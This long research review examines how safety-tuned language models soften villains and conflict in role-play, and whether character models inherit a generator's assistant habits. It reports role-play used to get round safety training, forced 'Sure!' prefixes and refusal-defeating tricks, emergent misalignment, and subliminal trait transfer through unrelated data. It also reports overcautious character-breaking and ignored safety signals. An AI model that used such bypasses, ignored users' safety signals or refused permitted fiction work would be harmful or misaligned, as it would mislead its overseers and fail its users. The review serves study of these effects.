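Here $N$ is the number of dialogues, and $\mathbf{u}_{\ell,i}$ and $\mathbf{a}_{\ell,i}$ are the internal states at the first token of the user's and the assistant's reflection on dialogue $i$. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the topic should mostly cancel out. For steering, the researchers scaled the vector to the state at each token $t$:

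$$\tilde{h}_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha \, \lVert h_{\ell,t} \rVert \, \frac{\mathbf{v}_{\ell}}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_{\ell} \rVert}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the strongest setting, the push is 30 per cent as long as the state it changes.

In the first test, the model wrote an opening request for each of 100 tasks, and an LLM judge scored from 1 to 5 how much each request read like a real user's. The criteria favoured short, informal messages that don't give all the information at once. Steering at layer 11 raised the score from 1.51 to 3.76, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. When the task was to assemble flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model wrote a request for someone to review the manual, organise the parts and tools, and guide it through each step. With steering, it wrote, "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture", and asked for guidance.

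The researchers then compared the vector with directions for 20 traits typical of assistants. The directions for accommodating, rational and cooperative pointed most strongly away from the user direction. This fits the idea that giving way is part of the assistant's default behaviour and not just its polite wording. But the similarities were modest, and a few traits, including deferential and patient, pointed towards the user direction, so that direction is not simply the opposite of an assistant's courtesy.

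The researchers found a drawback in longer chats when they compared real students' messages with those Qwen wrote while playing a struggling student in maths tutoring sessions.

| Share of messages that show | Real students | Unsteered model | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| A misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
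| A clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Jeong and colleagues report that steering exaggerated the instructed behaviour by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users. They probably got this figure by averaging the four gaps between the last column and the real students, which gives 18.0. Half of the combined gap comes from clarification questions, which the unsteered model already asked twice as often as real students did. Steering clearly made the match with real students worse for doubt and mistakes, but it brought misunderstandings close to the real rate, which the unsteered model had missed badly.

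The result was similar when the model had to predict at what point a user would give up on a chat. At the strongest setting, it predicted an exit in 67 per cent of dialogues, up from 48 per cent, but it picked the right moment in only 4.4 per cent, the same as before. A model with this problem that was playing a villain would turn nasty more often, but not at better-chosen moments.

The user direction favours short, casual messages, but a fictional character such as a courtly poisoner may need long, formal ones. When the prompt described a particular student, the most strongly steered conversations were also the most likely to rank last for how clearly they showed that student's habits. The experiment supports the idea that an assistant's manner persists in another role and that researchers can find a direction that counteracts it, but it does not provide a setting that would improve how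 a model plays a fictional character.

### Telling the generator not to soften

Few developers will steer a generator's internal state, and those who use a closed model can't, so most have to rely on the prompt. In the tutoring sessions, a detailed prompt helped far more than steering. Steering alone raised overall similarity to the real student from 2.61 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Adding a profile of the student's writing, behaviour and knowledge to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised it from 2.57 to 3.43. A general instruction to write like a user was less effective, and steering at the best layers beat it in the furniture test. Specific instructions about how this person talks and what he does when stuck seem to work better than naming a role.

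Some developers explicitly tell the generator not to soften the content. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini turn web pages, some about villains and domination, into questions and answers. They told it to keep any dark or violent tone, not to "sanitise, soften, or moralise the content", and not to add warnings or disclaimers.

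Vetter and colleagues report no run without the order, so their results don't show what effect it had. Some dark material does seem to have come through. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully elsewhere. Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.42 per cent of the time after training on pairs made from the selected pages, and 3.96 per cent after training on pairs made from random pages. But the choice of pages alone may explain this difference. The outputs were also answers to a user's question, not scenes, so a nasty answer could still be organised as tidily as an assistant's explanation.

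The closest test with a fictional role is in *RoleFUZZER*, which instructed three models to play an antagonist, maintain menace and stay in character. Simulated players had 240 eight-turn conversations with each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73 per cent of them. Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B-it had the opposite fault, continuing past the player's safety signals in 58 and 62 per cent. *RoleFUZZER* searched for difficult players, so these rates would be lower in ordinary use. Claude's failures were also concentrated where players tried to use controls outside the story, such as a pause button, which is supposed to interrupt the scene. Like Vetter and colleagues, the researchers did not test the models without the instructions.

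Two non-fiction roles in the same study, a tutor and a job interviewer, may be a better guide to how a model will play the moneylender, because they too depend on withholding what the other person is asking for. Qwen3-32B clearly broke its rule against giving complete solutions in 83.6 per cent of conversations as the tutor, and its rules on structured assessment in 81.1 per cent as the interviewer. The researchers suggest that an instruction fails when it conflicts with a default from training, and that in most of these cases the default is helpfulness. If so, a generator will follow "do not be polite" more easily than "do not give him the month".

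### Other explanations

A model might also keep its manner because it has copied many assistant answers. Phrases such as "it's important to note" would then turn up in a pirate's speech because they were common in training, without a default character causing them. In a relevant comparison, Vetter and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B on human-written web pages that GPT-4o-mini had tidied into answers while preserving their content and tone. In the run with the most misaligned answers, 4.58 per cent were misaligned and 32.08 per cent were incoherent. Training on pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch, based on pages in the same selection, led to 10.42 per cent misaligned answers and 9.58 per cent incoherent ones.

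Models may therefore learn more easily from model-written text. But web pages also make poor chat answers, and Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the format or the phrasing matters. The comparison also doesn't show how any of the generating models became polite.

Another of their results suggests that the manner is more than a set of stock phrases. They took a version of Gemma 2 9B that had become misaligned after training on harmful medical advice and strengthened a feature labelled "Polite uncertainty markers". The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.50 to 1.25 per cent. The label is an automatic summary of the text that activates the feature, and the test had only eight questions, each asked 30 times. Even so, if making a model hedge politely also makes it behave better, the hedges and the good behaviour are probably connected inside the model, and it would be hard for a generator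 to drop one and keep the other.

Human taste may be part of the cause. Developers often train assistants on people's choices between two replies. If raters lean towards wording that feels familiar, training will make that wording more likely, and the habit could carry over into every role. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier work for the broader idea that training for human preference and task completion builds in the assistant's bias. That work includes UserLM, a model trained to write the user's side of a chat. Jeong and colleagues' experiments don't separate the raters' influence from the rest of training. The idea is also compatible with a default persona, because it would explain how the persona acquired its habits.

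A model given a thin profile has to fill in the rest of the person from somewhere, and its default is the obvious source. Danilov and colleagues gave the model little more than "You are" and a short description, and the sample prompts in *The Assistant Axis* are one sentence long. The tutoring results show how much a fuller description can help. But neither study tested whether a rich profile would reduce the activity it found, and in a separate test by Jeong and colleagues, full profiles slightly lowered activity along the user direction.

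Thin profiles can't be the whole cause. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) gave each model a character profile and a scene and told it that it was an expert actor, but the models still failed to play villains. In the tutoring sessions, Qwen reached only 3.50 out of 5 even with the full profile and the length of the real student's messages. Part of that shortfall may be ordinary variation, since a real student wouldn't write the same conversation twice.

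## What happens to villains and conflict when a safety-tuned model writes them?

Much of what makes a good villain is behaviour that developers train assistants to avoid, so villains are an obvious place to look for the assistant's manner. Aligned models play villains worse than heroes, though not always by making them polite. They sometimes replace a villain's scheming with shouting. The largest fall in quality comes with characters who are merely selfish.

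The main evidence is a test called Moral RolePlay, which researchers at Tencent and Sun Yat-sen University presented in *Too Good to be Bad* in November 2025. They took scenes from CoSER, the data set of dialogue from novels, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label each character's traits and place the character on a four-level moral scale. Paragons, such as Jean Valjean, are virtuous. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but have faults or use questionable methods. Egoists put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, set out to hurt people.

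The test set has 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 at each level. Each model played its part from a profile and a scene, without extra training, so the study measured how models act, not what a training set contains.

An LLM judge listed every point where a character's speech, actions or thoughts conflicted with the assigned traits and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score for a character is

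$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the deductions, $D_m$ is the largest single deduction and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for the fact that a character who talks more has more chances to slip.

| Level | Share of full data set | Mean score | Third-person prompt | First-person prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
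| Paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 | 3.19 | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 | 2.68 | 2.71 | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 | 2.60 | 2.61 | 2.59 | 2.57 |

Paragons score 0.59 points higher than villains on average. Each deduction point lowers the score by at least half a point, so the average villain loses about one more deduction point than the average paragon. That is a real difference across 200 characters per level, but performance doesn't collapse on villains, and models also make many mistakes with heroes.

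### The selfish are nearly as hard as the wicked

Most of the decline, 0.43, comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. The further decline from egoists to villains is only 0.09, and the paper gives no margins of error, so it could be noise.

The moneylender who refuses the fisherman another month is probably an egoist on this scale, since he wants his money but has no particular wish to ruin anyone. To play him well, a model has to turn down a request, which goes against its training to help even when nothing in the scene is dangerous. The drop for egoists fits that explanation, although the researchers don't report how many of the inconsistencies involved unwanted kindness. Egoists outnumber villains by more than ten to one in the full collection of 54,591 character portrayals, so an editor who checked only the villains would miss most of the characters at risk.

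Two changes to the set-up made almost no difference. When the researchers told the model that it was the character, instead of telling it that it was playing a role, the scores fell in the same way. They also compared seven models with and without explicit reasoning before the answer. The paper suggests that reasoning may make a model overcautious, but the average villain score only dropped from 2.59 to 2.57 with reasoning. That decline came entirely from Qwen3-Max, which went from 2.48 to 2.33. The average of the other six didn't change, and three of them played villains slightly better when they reasoned.

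Negative traits had the highest average penalty, at 3.41 points, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains' negative traits, the highest penalties were for hypocrisy (3.55), deceitfulness (3.54) and selfishness (3.52). The researchers conclude that models have the most trouble portraying traits that contradict honesty and helpfulness.

However, the trait figures don't fit the theory neatly. "Manipulative", which the abstract names as one of the hardest traits, had a penalty of 3.39 among villains, slightly below the average for negative traits. Loyalty is a bigger problem for the theory, because assistants aren't trained to avoid it. Loyal paragons had a penalty of 3.43, more than cruel villains (3.33), and the 23 loyal villains had the highest published penalty of any trait, at 3.74. Loyalty may be hard to play because it depends on knowing exactly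 whom a character would protect and what they would give up to do so, which has little to do with safety.

### Maeve and Erawan

The paper presents one scene in detail, from Sarah J. Maas's *Throne of Glass* novels. Maeve, an ancient queen who gets her way through charm and deceit, comes alone to the tower of Erawan, a suspicious and domineering king, and wants him to let her in. In the original, she tries to seduce him by taking the shapes of two other women. He turns her down because she is his brother's wife.

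GLM-4.6, the model with the highest villain score, wrote a scene in which the two sides provoke each other in small ways and neither concedes much. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, wrote a heated argument in which Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he shoves her and threatens to send her back "in pieces".

The judge deducted four points from each of GLM's characters. Claude's Maeve lost five points for giving away the location of a key and three for snarling. Claude's Erawan lost four for revealing family history and four for the shoving. The researchers don't give the number of turns. If each character spoke five times, GLM's Maeve and Erawan would each score

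$$S = 5 - 0.5(4) - 0.1(4) + 0.15(5) = 3.35$$

and Claude's would score

$$S_{\text{Maeve}} = 5 - 0.5(8) - 0.1(5) + 0.15(5) = 1.25$$

$$S_{\text{Erawan}} = 5 - 0.5(8) - 0.1(4) + 0.15(5) = 1.35$$

Most readers would probably agree that GLM's version is better, but the deductions are questionable. The judge described one of GLM's faults as "slightly out of character" but gave it a severity of four out of five. It also penalised Claude's Erawan for talking about his brother, although in the novel Erawan gives his brother as the reason for refusing Maeve. Claude's Erawan may have told her far more than the original did, but without that deduction he would score 3.35, the same as GLM's.

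Claude's Maeve is harsh enough that a search for hedges or sympathy would find nothing wrong with her. Her most damaging mistake is handing over vital information and getting nothing for it, much as an assistant answers a question because somebody asked. In the terms used for sorting contaminated lines, she has a villain's register but her conduct is still partly an assistant's, so an editor who judged villains by how nasty they sound would keep this dialogue.

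The villains that models played best and worst fit this pattern fairly well. Two loud villains had low average penalties, with 1.29 for Francis Begbie, the brawler from *Trainspotting*, and 1.39 for Detta Walker, the furious second personality of a character in Stephen King's *The Dark Tower*. Kate, the patient schemer of *East of Eden*, had 3.70. One exception is Old Whateley, a manipulative recluse from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, who had 1.11.

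The researchers suspect that cunning turns into shouting because safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression. A simpler possibility is that models are bad at subtext. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), professional writers who judged stories by earlier models complained that the characters lacked subtext, and one compared the stories to Drax, a Marvel character who takes everything literally. Maeve's seduction is almost all subtext. A model that can't write a character who says one thing and means another will have her state her hostile intentions openly. If this is the cause, models should also do badly with kind characters who are hiding something, such as a nurse who keeps a diagnosis from a patient. Moral RolePlay doesn't compare characters with and without secrets at the same moral level, so it can't separate the two explanations.

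### Is safety training the cause?

*Too Good to be Bad* tested only aligned models. It didn't include base models or compare versions of one model with more and less safety training. The paper presents its results as evidence that safety alignment suppresses villainy, but it infers that link from which characters the models played poorly.

Two of the alternative explanations can be checked against the published figures, and neither explains the large drop, which comes at the egoists. The first is that villains are rare. They make up only 2.6 per cent of the full data set, and if they are as rare in the fiction that models learn from, models have had less practice with them. Egoists, however, are more common than paragons. The second is that villains have more complicated profiles, which give the judge more to find fault with. Villains do have more labelled traits than paragons (about 6.8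 each, against 6.2), but egoists have fewer than either, at about 6.0.

Two other explanations are harder to rule out. Scenes with egoists may be more difficult, because the people in them want incompatible things and conceal their aims. The researchers balanced the number of characters at each level, but they didn't put heroes and egoists into matched scenes. The turn bonus could also contribute. A character who speaks four fewer turns scores 0.6 points lower, as much as the whole gap between paragons and villains, and the researchers don't report turn counts by level.

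The other is the judge, which was an LLM, and the paper reports no comparison with human ratings. This is a particular problem for deceit, because a good liar sounds sincere. If a deceitful courtier speaks warmly to the man he is about to betray, a judge that treats the warmth as sincere will mark it as inconsistent with his profile. The model would then lose points for portraying him well, and would lose the most on the traits that seem hardest.

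For their other argument, the researchers compare villain scores with the ranking on Arena, where people vote between replies from anonymous models. GLM-4.6 was first for villains but tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first on Arena and came fourteenth for villains. Across all 18 entries (some models appear twice, with and without reasoning), the correlation between the two scores is about 0.04, so popularity in chat is almost unrelated to how well a model plays villains. But if the training that makes a model pleasant to chat with also ruined its villains, the correlation should be clearly negative.

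The Claude models are the researchers' main example of strong safety training making models worse at playing villains. They ranked low, between tenth and sixteenth, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max took the bottom two places. The Claude entries scored 0.64 to 0.81 points lower on villains than on paragons, and the two entries for xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 0.72 and 0.75 points lower. The researchers called some models highly aligned based on reputation and had no measure of how much safety training each had received.

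The steering experiments described earlier are better evidence of a cause, because pushing a model towards its assistant persona made an extremist character milder. Moral RolePlay found that aligned models from many developers are worse at playing selfish and malicious characters, across hundreds of roles, but it can't show how much of that comes from alignment.

### The lich who becomes an adviser

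In Moral RolePlay, models continue a scene without anyone outside the story trying to win the villain over. *RoleFUZZER*, from October 2026, tests such attempts with simulated players, who bargain with the antagonist, plead for mercy and try to redeem him. He is Lord Malachar the Undying, an undead king in a fantasy game.

One of his four rules is to maintain menace. He clearly breaks it if he becomes friendly, agrees to an alliance or turns into an adviser or guide. Smaller lapses include showing real remorse, hedging threats and giving useful information that serves no hostile purpose. The rule covers conduct as well as tone, so Maeve would breach it by freely giving away the key's location. The other rules are to stay in character, to respect players' safety signals and to create fear without graphic detail or hatred that mirrors real prejudice. In the table, the first figure is the percentage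 of conversations with any breach, and the second is the percentage with a clear breach.

| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Gemma4-31B-it | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain menace | 17.0 / 0.5 | 39.9 / 8.3 | 73.0 / 27.0 |
| Stay in character | 10.5 / 4.0 | 41.3 / 19.7 | 77.3 / 73.0 |
| Respect safety signals | 85.5 / 58.0 | 83.5 / 62.4 | 35.7 / 3.8 |
| Keep intensity within the genre | 60.0 / 19.0 | 64.7 / 11.9 | 26.5 / 0.5 |

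Claude softened the villain far more often than the other two. In 27 per cent of conversations, its Malachar clearly stopped being an enemy, and in another 46 per cent he weakened in some smaller way. Qwen's Malachar almost never gave in completely. As a tutor, the same Qwen model gave complete solutions in most of its conversations, so how easily a model gives in can depend on its role. The role's description may be part of the reason, since "You are the antagonist. Act like it" discourages kindness more than an instruction to tutor someone does.

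Claude's figure for menace probably includes some conversations in which it had already stepped out of the story, because the judge scores every rule separately and a model that stops to explain that this is a game will usually sound friendly as well. The rules can also conflict. Malachar has to back down when a player uses the safeword "lantern", and a judge might count that as lost menace. Human annotators agreed with the judge about clear breaches in 86.1 per cent of their ratings for this role, the lowest of the five roles in the study.

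*RoleFUZZER* attributes Claude's behaviour to strong safety training, citing *Too Good to be Bad* in support. Its own results show that an antagonist can turn into a helper within eight turns, but they don't independently confirm the cause, because the three models tested come from different developers and differ in much more than safety training.

### Stories in which little goes wrong

A model that writes whole scenes also determines who wins, and some evidence suggests that models soften plots as well as characters. This evidence comes from studies of generated stories, not of models playing single characters.

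GPT-4 rarely wrote stories that end in ruin. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) sorted human and GPT-4 stories by how the main character's fortunes rise and fall. A steady fall accounted for 14.6 per cent of the human stories and 1.3 per cent of GPT-4's. A fall, a rise and a second fall accounted for 9.3 and 1.7 per cent. A steady rise was more common in GPT-4's stories, at 13.0 per cent compared with 4.4 per cent of the human ones. The paper mentions training on human preferences as one possible explanation but doesn't test it.

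Relationships between characters show the same tendency. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) turned science-fiction stories into networks, with characters as points and their positive or negative relationships as links. In the models' stories, friendly characters formed tightly connected groups and hostile links were sparse. Hostile links were denser and more clustered in the human stories. A villain in a model's story may therefore have hostile relationships with fewer characters.

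Neither study looked at text written to train another model. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) did, although its data was social media posts, not fiction. GPT-4 was given a human post labeled with its social purpose and wrote a similar one. Automatic classifiers then compared the emotions in each pair. When the label was conflict, GPT-4's posts tended to be neutral in tone, and when it was power, they contained less anger than the human ones. GPT-4 softened the conflict even though it had the human post as an example to follow.

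The wider research is mixed. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes generated stories as uniformly positive and low in excitement compared with human ones. But it cites a study in which readers' ratings of authenticity, empathy and emotional engagement did not distinguish GPT-4's stories from highly rated human ones. It also notes that stories by paid crowd-workers show some of the same biases as those by models. Cheerful endings may come partly from the training text or from the task of writing a short story for a stranger, not only from alignment.

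A developer who chooses a generator only by its score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, one of the most widely used creative-writing benchmarks, would be selecting for fluent prose and could easily end up with villains who pose no threat. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) found that none of the benchmark's 22 criteria measures tension directly. Models scored between 81 and 84 on it, above every group of human stories, including fiction from the *New Yorker*, though high scores were to be expected because the researchers had picked models from the top of the benchmark's leaderboard. The researchers' own measure tests how well a story's ending can be forecast. By that measure, the models' stories became predictable well before they ended, while the professional fiction held its tension almost to the last page.

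### A narrator that lets the player die

In Latitude's text-adventure game AI Dungeon, a language model narrates whatever the player tries to do. Players repeatedly complained that modern models were too nice and never let them fail or die, according to AI Dungeon's *Wayfarer 12B*, the public description of a model that Latitude built in response. Latitude blames alignment training. Featherless' *Wayfarer 12B* (2025), a hosting service's page for the model, lists its publication date as 3 January 2025.

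The company fine-tuned Mistral's Nemo base model in two stages. The first used 180,000 examples of instructions and replies in chat format. The second used an equal mix of synthetic text adventures and role-play. For the adventures, one model narrated existing AI Dungeon scenarios while another played the user in five different styles. Neither could see the other's instructions, so the player could surprise the narrator. Each game ran until it reached about 8,000 tokens or the main character died. The developers deliberately made the data pessimistic, with frequent failure and no protection for the hero. In the sample exchange, a player peers into the darkness, and the narrator replies that a monster has eaten him and the game is over.

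AI Dungeon reports that players liked the model more than expected, but publishes no test results or comparison with a model trained on gentler data. So it isn't clear whether players liked it because of the base model, the pessimistic stories or both. The company doesn't name the models that wrote the adventures. If they were aligned models, the developers found a way to get harsh outcomes from them, and that method would be useful to know.

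Letting the hero die is also easier than writing a good villain, because a narrator can kill a player in one sentence and a monster doesn't have to lie to anyone. Wayfarer was trained to correct plots in which nothing bad happens, and its page doesn't show whether it can write a capable schemer. The successor, from August 2025, has much the same aim. Featherless' *Wayfarer 2 12B* (2025) describes slower pacing, more detailed replies and higher stakes, again with frequent failure and death.

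### The case for restraint

Developers have good reasons to limit what a model will do in character. People often use role-play to get around safety training by telling a model to become someone who has no rules. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) describes this as a major weakness in model safety and cites earlier work on the risks that role-play fine-tuning introduces. A character model that learns to manipulate convincingly inside a story might also do it outside one. Developers also have to consider the players, some of whom are children and some of whom become upset by a scene they chose to start.

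Labeling a scene as fiction is the usual answer to this problem, but it has limits. A prompt can state that the model is an actor, that the characters are invented and that the villain's views are his own. *Too Good to be Bad* calls for alignment methods that use this context to distinguish a portrayal of harm from actual harm. But the paper's own prompt already described the models as actors, and they still portrayed villains less well than heroes. Anyone who wants harmful material can also use the same label, so it doesn't show that a request is safe.

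A more useful question is what a line could do outside the story. Nobody can use Joffrey's demand for a man's head to hurt anyone, but a poisoner's working recipe is dangerous whoever recites it. Manipulation falls somewhere between the two, because a speech that talks an invented widow out of her savings might also work on a real one. So the argument for holding back is stronger for skilled deceit than for threats and insults. If the researchers are right about why Maeve shouted, Claude's training had led it to make roughly this distinction, which weakened the scene somewhat.

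*RoleFUZZER* lets the villain Malachar be as contemptuous as he likes until a player uses the safeword, gives an age under 18 or shows real distress. He then has to ease off or stop, preferably with a brief pause that stays lightly in character. None of the three models reliably managed both the menace and the response to safety signals. Qwen kept up the menace but often ignored the signals, while Claude usually respected them but often failed to keep him villainous.

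No real player is present to be frightened when a model generates training data, so there is less reason to soften the villain. But the character model trained on that data will be used by real players, and if the villains never relent, it will have no examples of stopping. Its developer could include scenes in which a player asks for a pause and the villain grants it, along with many more in which a character begs for mercy within the story and doesn't get it.

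## Does a character model trained on such dialogue take over the generator's habits?

A character model trained on such dialogue probably does take over the generator's habits. Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce whatever its examples contain, and in the closest experiments, models pick up recognisable habits from the model that wrote their training examples. However, nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would keep the characters and scenes fixed, change only the generator, and count how often the resulting character models hedge, reassure or give way. The available evidence comes from trained models, but few of them play characters.

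### Seventy per cent becomes seventy-seven

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the example replies, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, so the model must divide them among the replies that could follow a prompt $x$. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the share of examples in which reply $y$ follows that prompt, the average loss is

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x) \;=\; H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

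The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the replies are, and training can't change it. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities $\pi$ are from the frequencies in the data, and it is zero only when the two match. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each reply exactly as often as it appears in the data. As Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues point out in *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024), developers choose a teacher because its answers are better overall, but the objective does not single out the qualities that make them better.

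Suppose that a villain concedes in 70 per cent of his replies in the training data and refuses in the other 30. If we treat this as one binary choice with probability $p$ of conceding, the loss is

$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

If the villain concedes in 70% of the training examples, a model that concedes with probability $p$ has an expected loss of $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$. The slope of this loss, $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 0.7$. A model that conceded less often would have a higher loss, even if the villain is merciless according to the profile.

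The villain may concede even more often in use. Models usually sample their words at a set temperature $T$, and a temperature below 1 makes likely choices likelier:

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

If the villain has a 70 per cent chance of conceding at $T = 1$, that chance rises to about 77 per cent at $T = 0.7$, the default for the two Qwen chat models in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*. It approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero.

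Real models sample one token at a time, so the size of the effect depends on how repetitive the wording is. If every concession starts with the same word, the refusals are split evenly among three other opening words, and the opening word settles the outcome, the same temperature raises concessions to about 84 per cent. If instead the refusals all share one opening word and the concessions are split evenly among seven, concessions fall to about 59 per cent. An assistant's stock phrases are a problem partly because lower temperatures favour responses that a model always words the same way.

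This argument applies to a perfectly trained model answering prompts from its training data. In practice, training stops before the model is perfect, and a character model has to speak for characters it has never seen. It could learn that merciless people refuse and gentle people concede, if the data shows that difference. But a manner that all the characters share may be easier to learn than the differences between them. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports a similar result with human data. Models fine-tuned on real students' messages matched the students' style much better than prompted models did, but they sounded much the same whichever student they were playing.

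### Changing only the teacher

The closest test in role-play is *OpenCharacter*'s comparison of generators. The models trained on their data ranked in the same order as the generators themselves, but the ranking measured how well their speech suited a persona, not how much they sounded like assistants.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, ran a cleaner test outside role-play. They gave the same prompts to two aligned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and trained one copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on each set of answers. A classifier could then tell the two Qwen models apart with 98.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues. This made the models hard to tell apart, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent.

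These figures show that teachers leave clear marks, but they don't show what those marks are. A classifier that saw only the formatting of answers by four aligned models, such as bold text and bullet points, still identified which model had written them 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The two Qwen models might therefore differ mainly in formatting, which would hardly matter in the dialogue of a pirate character. But classifiers did even better when the formatting was removed and the words were shuffled (88.9 per cent), and when another model had paraphrased the answers (92.2 per cent). Word choice and content evidently account for much of what distinguishes a model, although Sun and colleagues tested only the original models in this way, not the students.

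The older experiments by Shimabucoro and colleagues show that students don't copy everything. They trained three student models on answers from two teachers to 52,000 everyday instructions. When the students acted as judges, their agreement with their teacher rose by as much as 13.2 per cent. But answers more than doubled in length both when LLaMA-2-7B learned from Mixtral and when Mixtral learned from LLaMA-2-7B. Copying can't explain both increases, so something else in the training must have lengthened at least one model's answers.

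The generator's habits can also be desirable. *CharacterBox* (2024) fine-tuned weaker models on scenes by models that were good at role-play and reported significant improvements. If a student can learn to play complex characters this way, it can presumably also learn its teacher's unwanted courtesy, but the test measured only role-playing ability.

### A polite man trained into the weights

In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, researchers deliberately set out to give a model a kind, honest and polite character, an effect a contaminated data set might have by accident. They wanted the model to resist harmful requests because of its character rather than memorised refusals. Qwen3-Max invented the character, a fictional man who "never offends others", and answered questions in his voice. Most of the questions came from two personality tests and a survey of social values, and Qwen3-Max turned many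 of them into everyday situations, such as an invitation from a new neighbour. The data also included 240 harmful requests, which he refuses on grounds of conscience.

The researchers then left the man's profile out of the training data. A student saw only questions and answers, so it had to learn his character from his replies. One pass through the data was about 1,300 examples, and training a student took less than five minutes.

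They trained six models this way and compared each with a copy trained on a similar amount of ordinary chat dialogue plus plain refusals of the same harmful requests. The clearest difference came when they forced the models to begin a harmful answer with "Sure!" Llama 3.1 8B went on to produce harmful content 42.6 per cent of the time after the ordinary training and 16.5 per cent after the safe-role training. It was also more willing to answer harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, fully answering 54 per cent of them instead of 30. (Qwen3-Max, which wrote the training answers, was also the judge for the harmless questions.)

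So training on example replies alone can build a manner into a model's weights, and that manner can affect more than the opening words. But the researchers measured safety and the consistency of the model's answers to a personality test, not politeness. A consistently rude model could score just as well on consistency. Their examples also lacked a profile, an important difference from character training, where nearly every example has one that the model can associate with the manner. Without a profile, the polite man almost inevitably becomes the model's default.

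The study also includes a model that may have inherited a habit by accident. LRC-4B counts as a base model, but its developers had distilled it from an aligned Qwen model. Before any safe-role training, it answered about 14 per cent of plain harmful requests, compared with 52 to 69 per cent for the other three base models. The researchers think it inherited this caution from the Qwen model. The caution was shallow, because LRC-4B gave harmful answers more than 70 per cent of the time when the same kinds of request included tricks designed to defeat refusals. A character model could similarly inherit an assistant's reflexes without its judgement, although this case doesn't show that imitating dialogue would be enough to cause that.

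### Traits in unrelated data

The habits described so far are visible in the text, but in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can also acquire a trait from data that appears unrelated to it. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then discarded any output containing more than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the owl.

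Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. If they do, learning to match the teacher's outputs pushes the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's moved, so the student picks up the teacher's love of owls while learning from the numbers. In their experiments, the trait did not pass between different base models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. For each pairing, they counted the students that preferred the chosen animal more than any control student did. The control students had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

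| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. Results from larger models are similar. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found only weak transfer between different base models, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used ordinary answers to instructions, which are closer to dialogue than lists of numbers are. A Qwen student became much better at counting letters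 after training on unrelated answers from a Qwen teacher with that skill. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control.

Subliminal learning is therefore a minor concern for a developer who trains Qwen on dialogue by Claude. But using a different starting model doesn't prevent ordinary imitation, because any student model can learn the courtesy from the text. In Sun and colleagues' study, Qwen student models with Llama and Gemma teachers still took on distinct manners.

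The concern is greater when generator and student share a base model, because deleting every hedge and apology from the data might not stop the student from learning the trait behind them. This could apply to the last stage of KuaiRP, in which the developers distilled a role-playing Qwen3 back into the original Qwen3. Most of these experiments involve simple preferences, such as a love of owls, though, and nobody has shown that a tendency to give way transfers like this.

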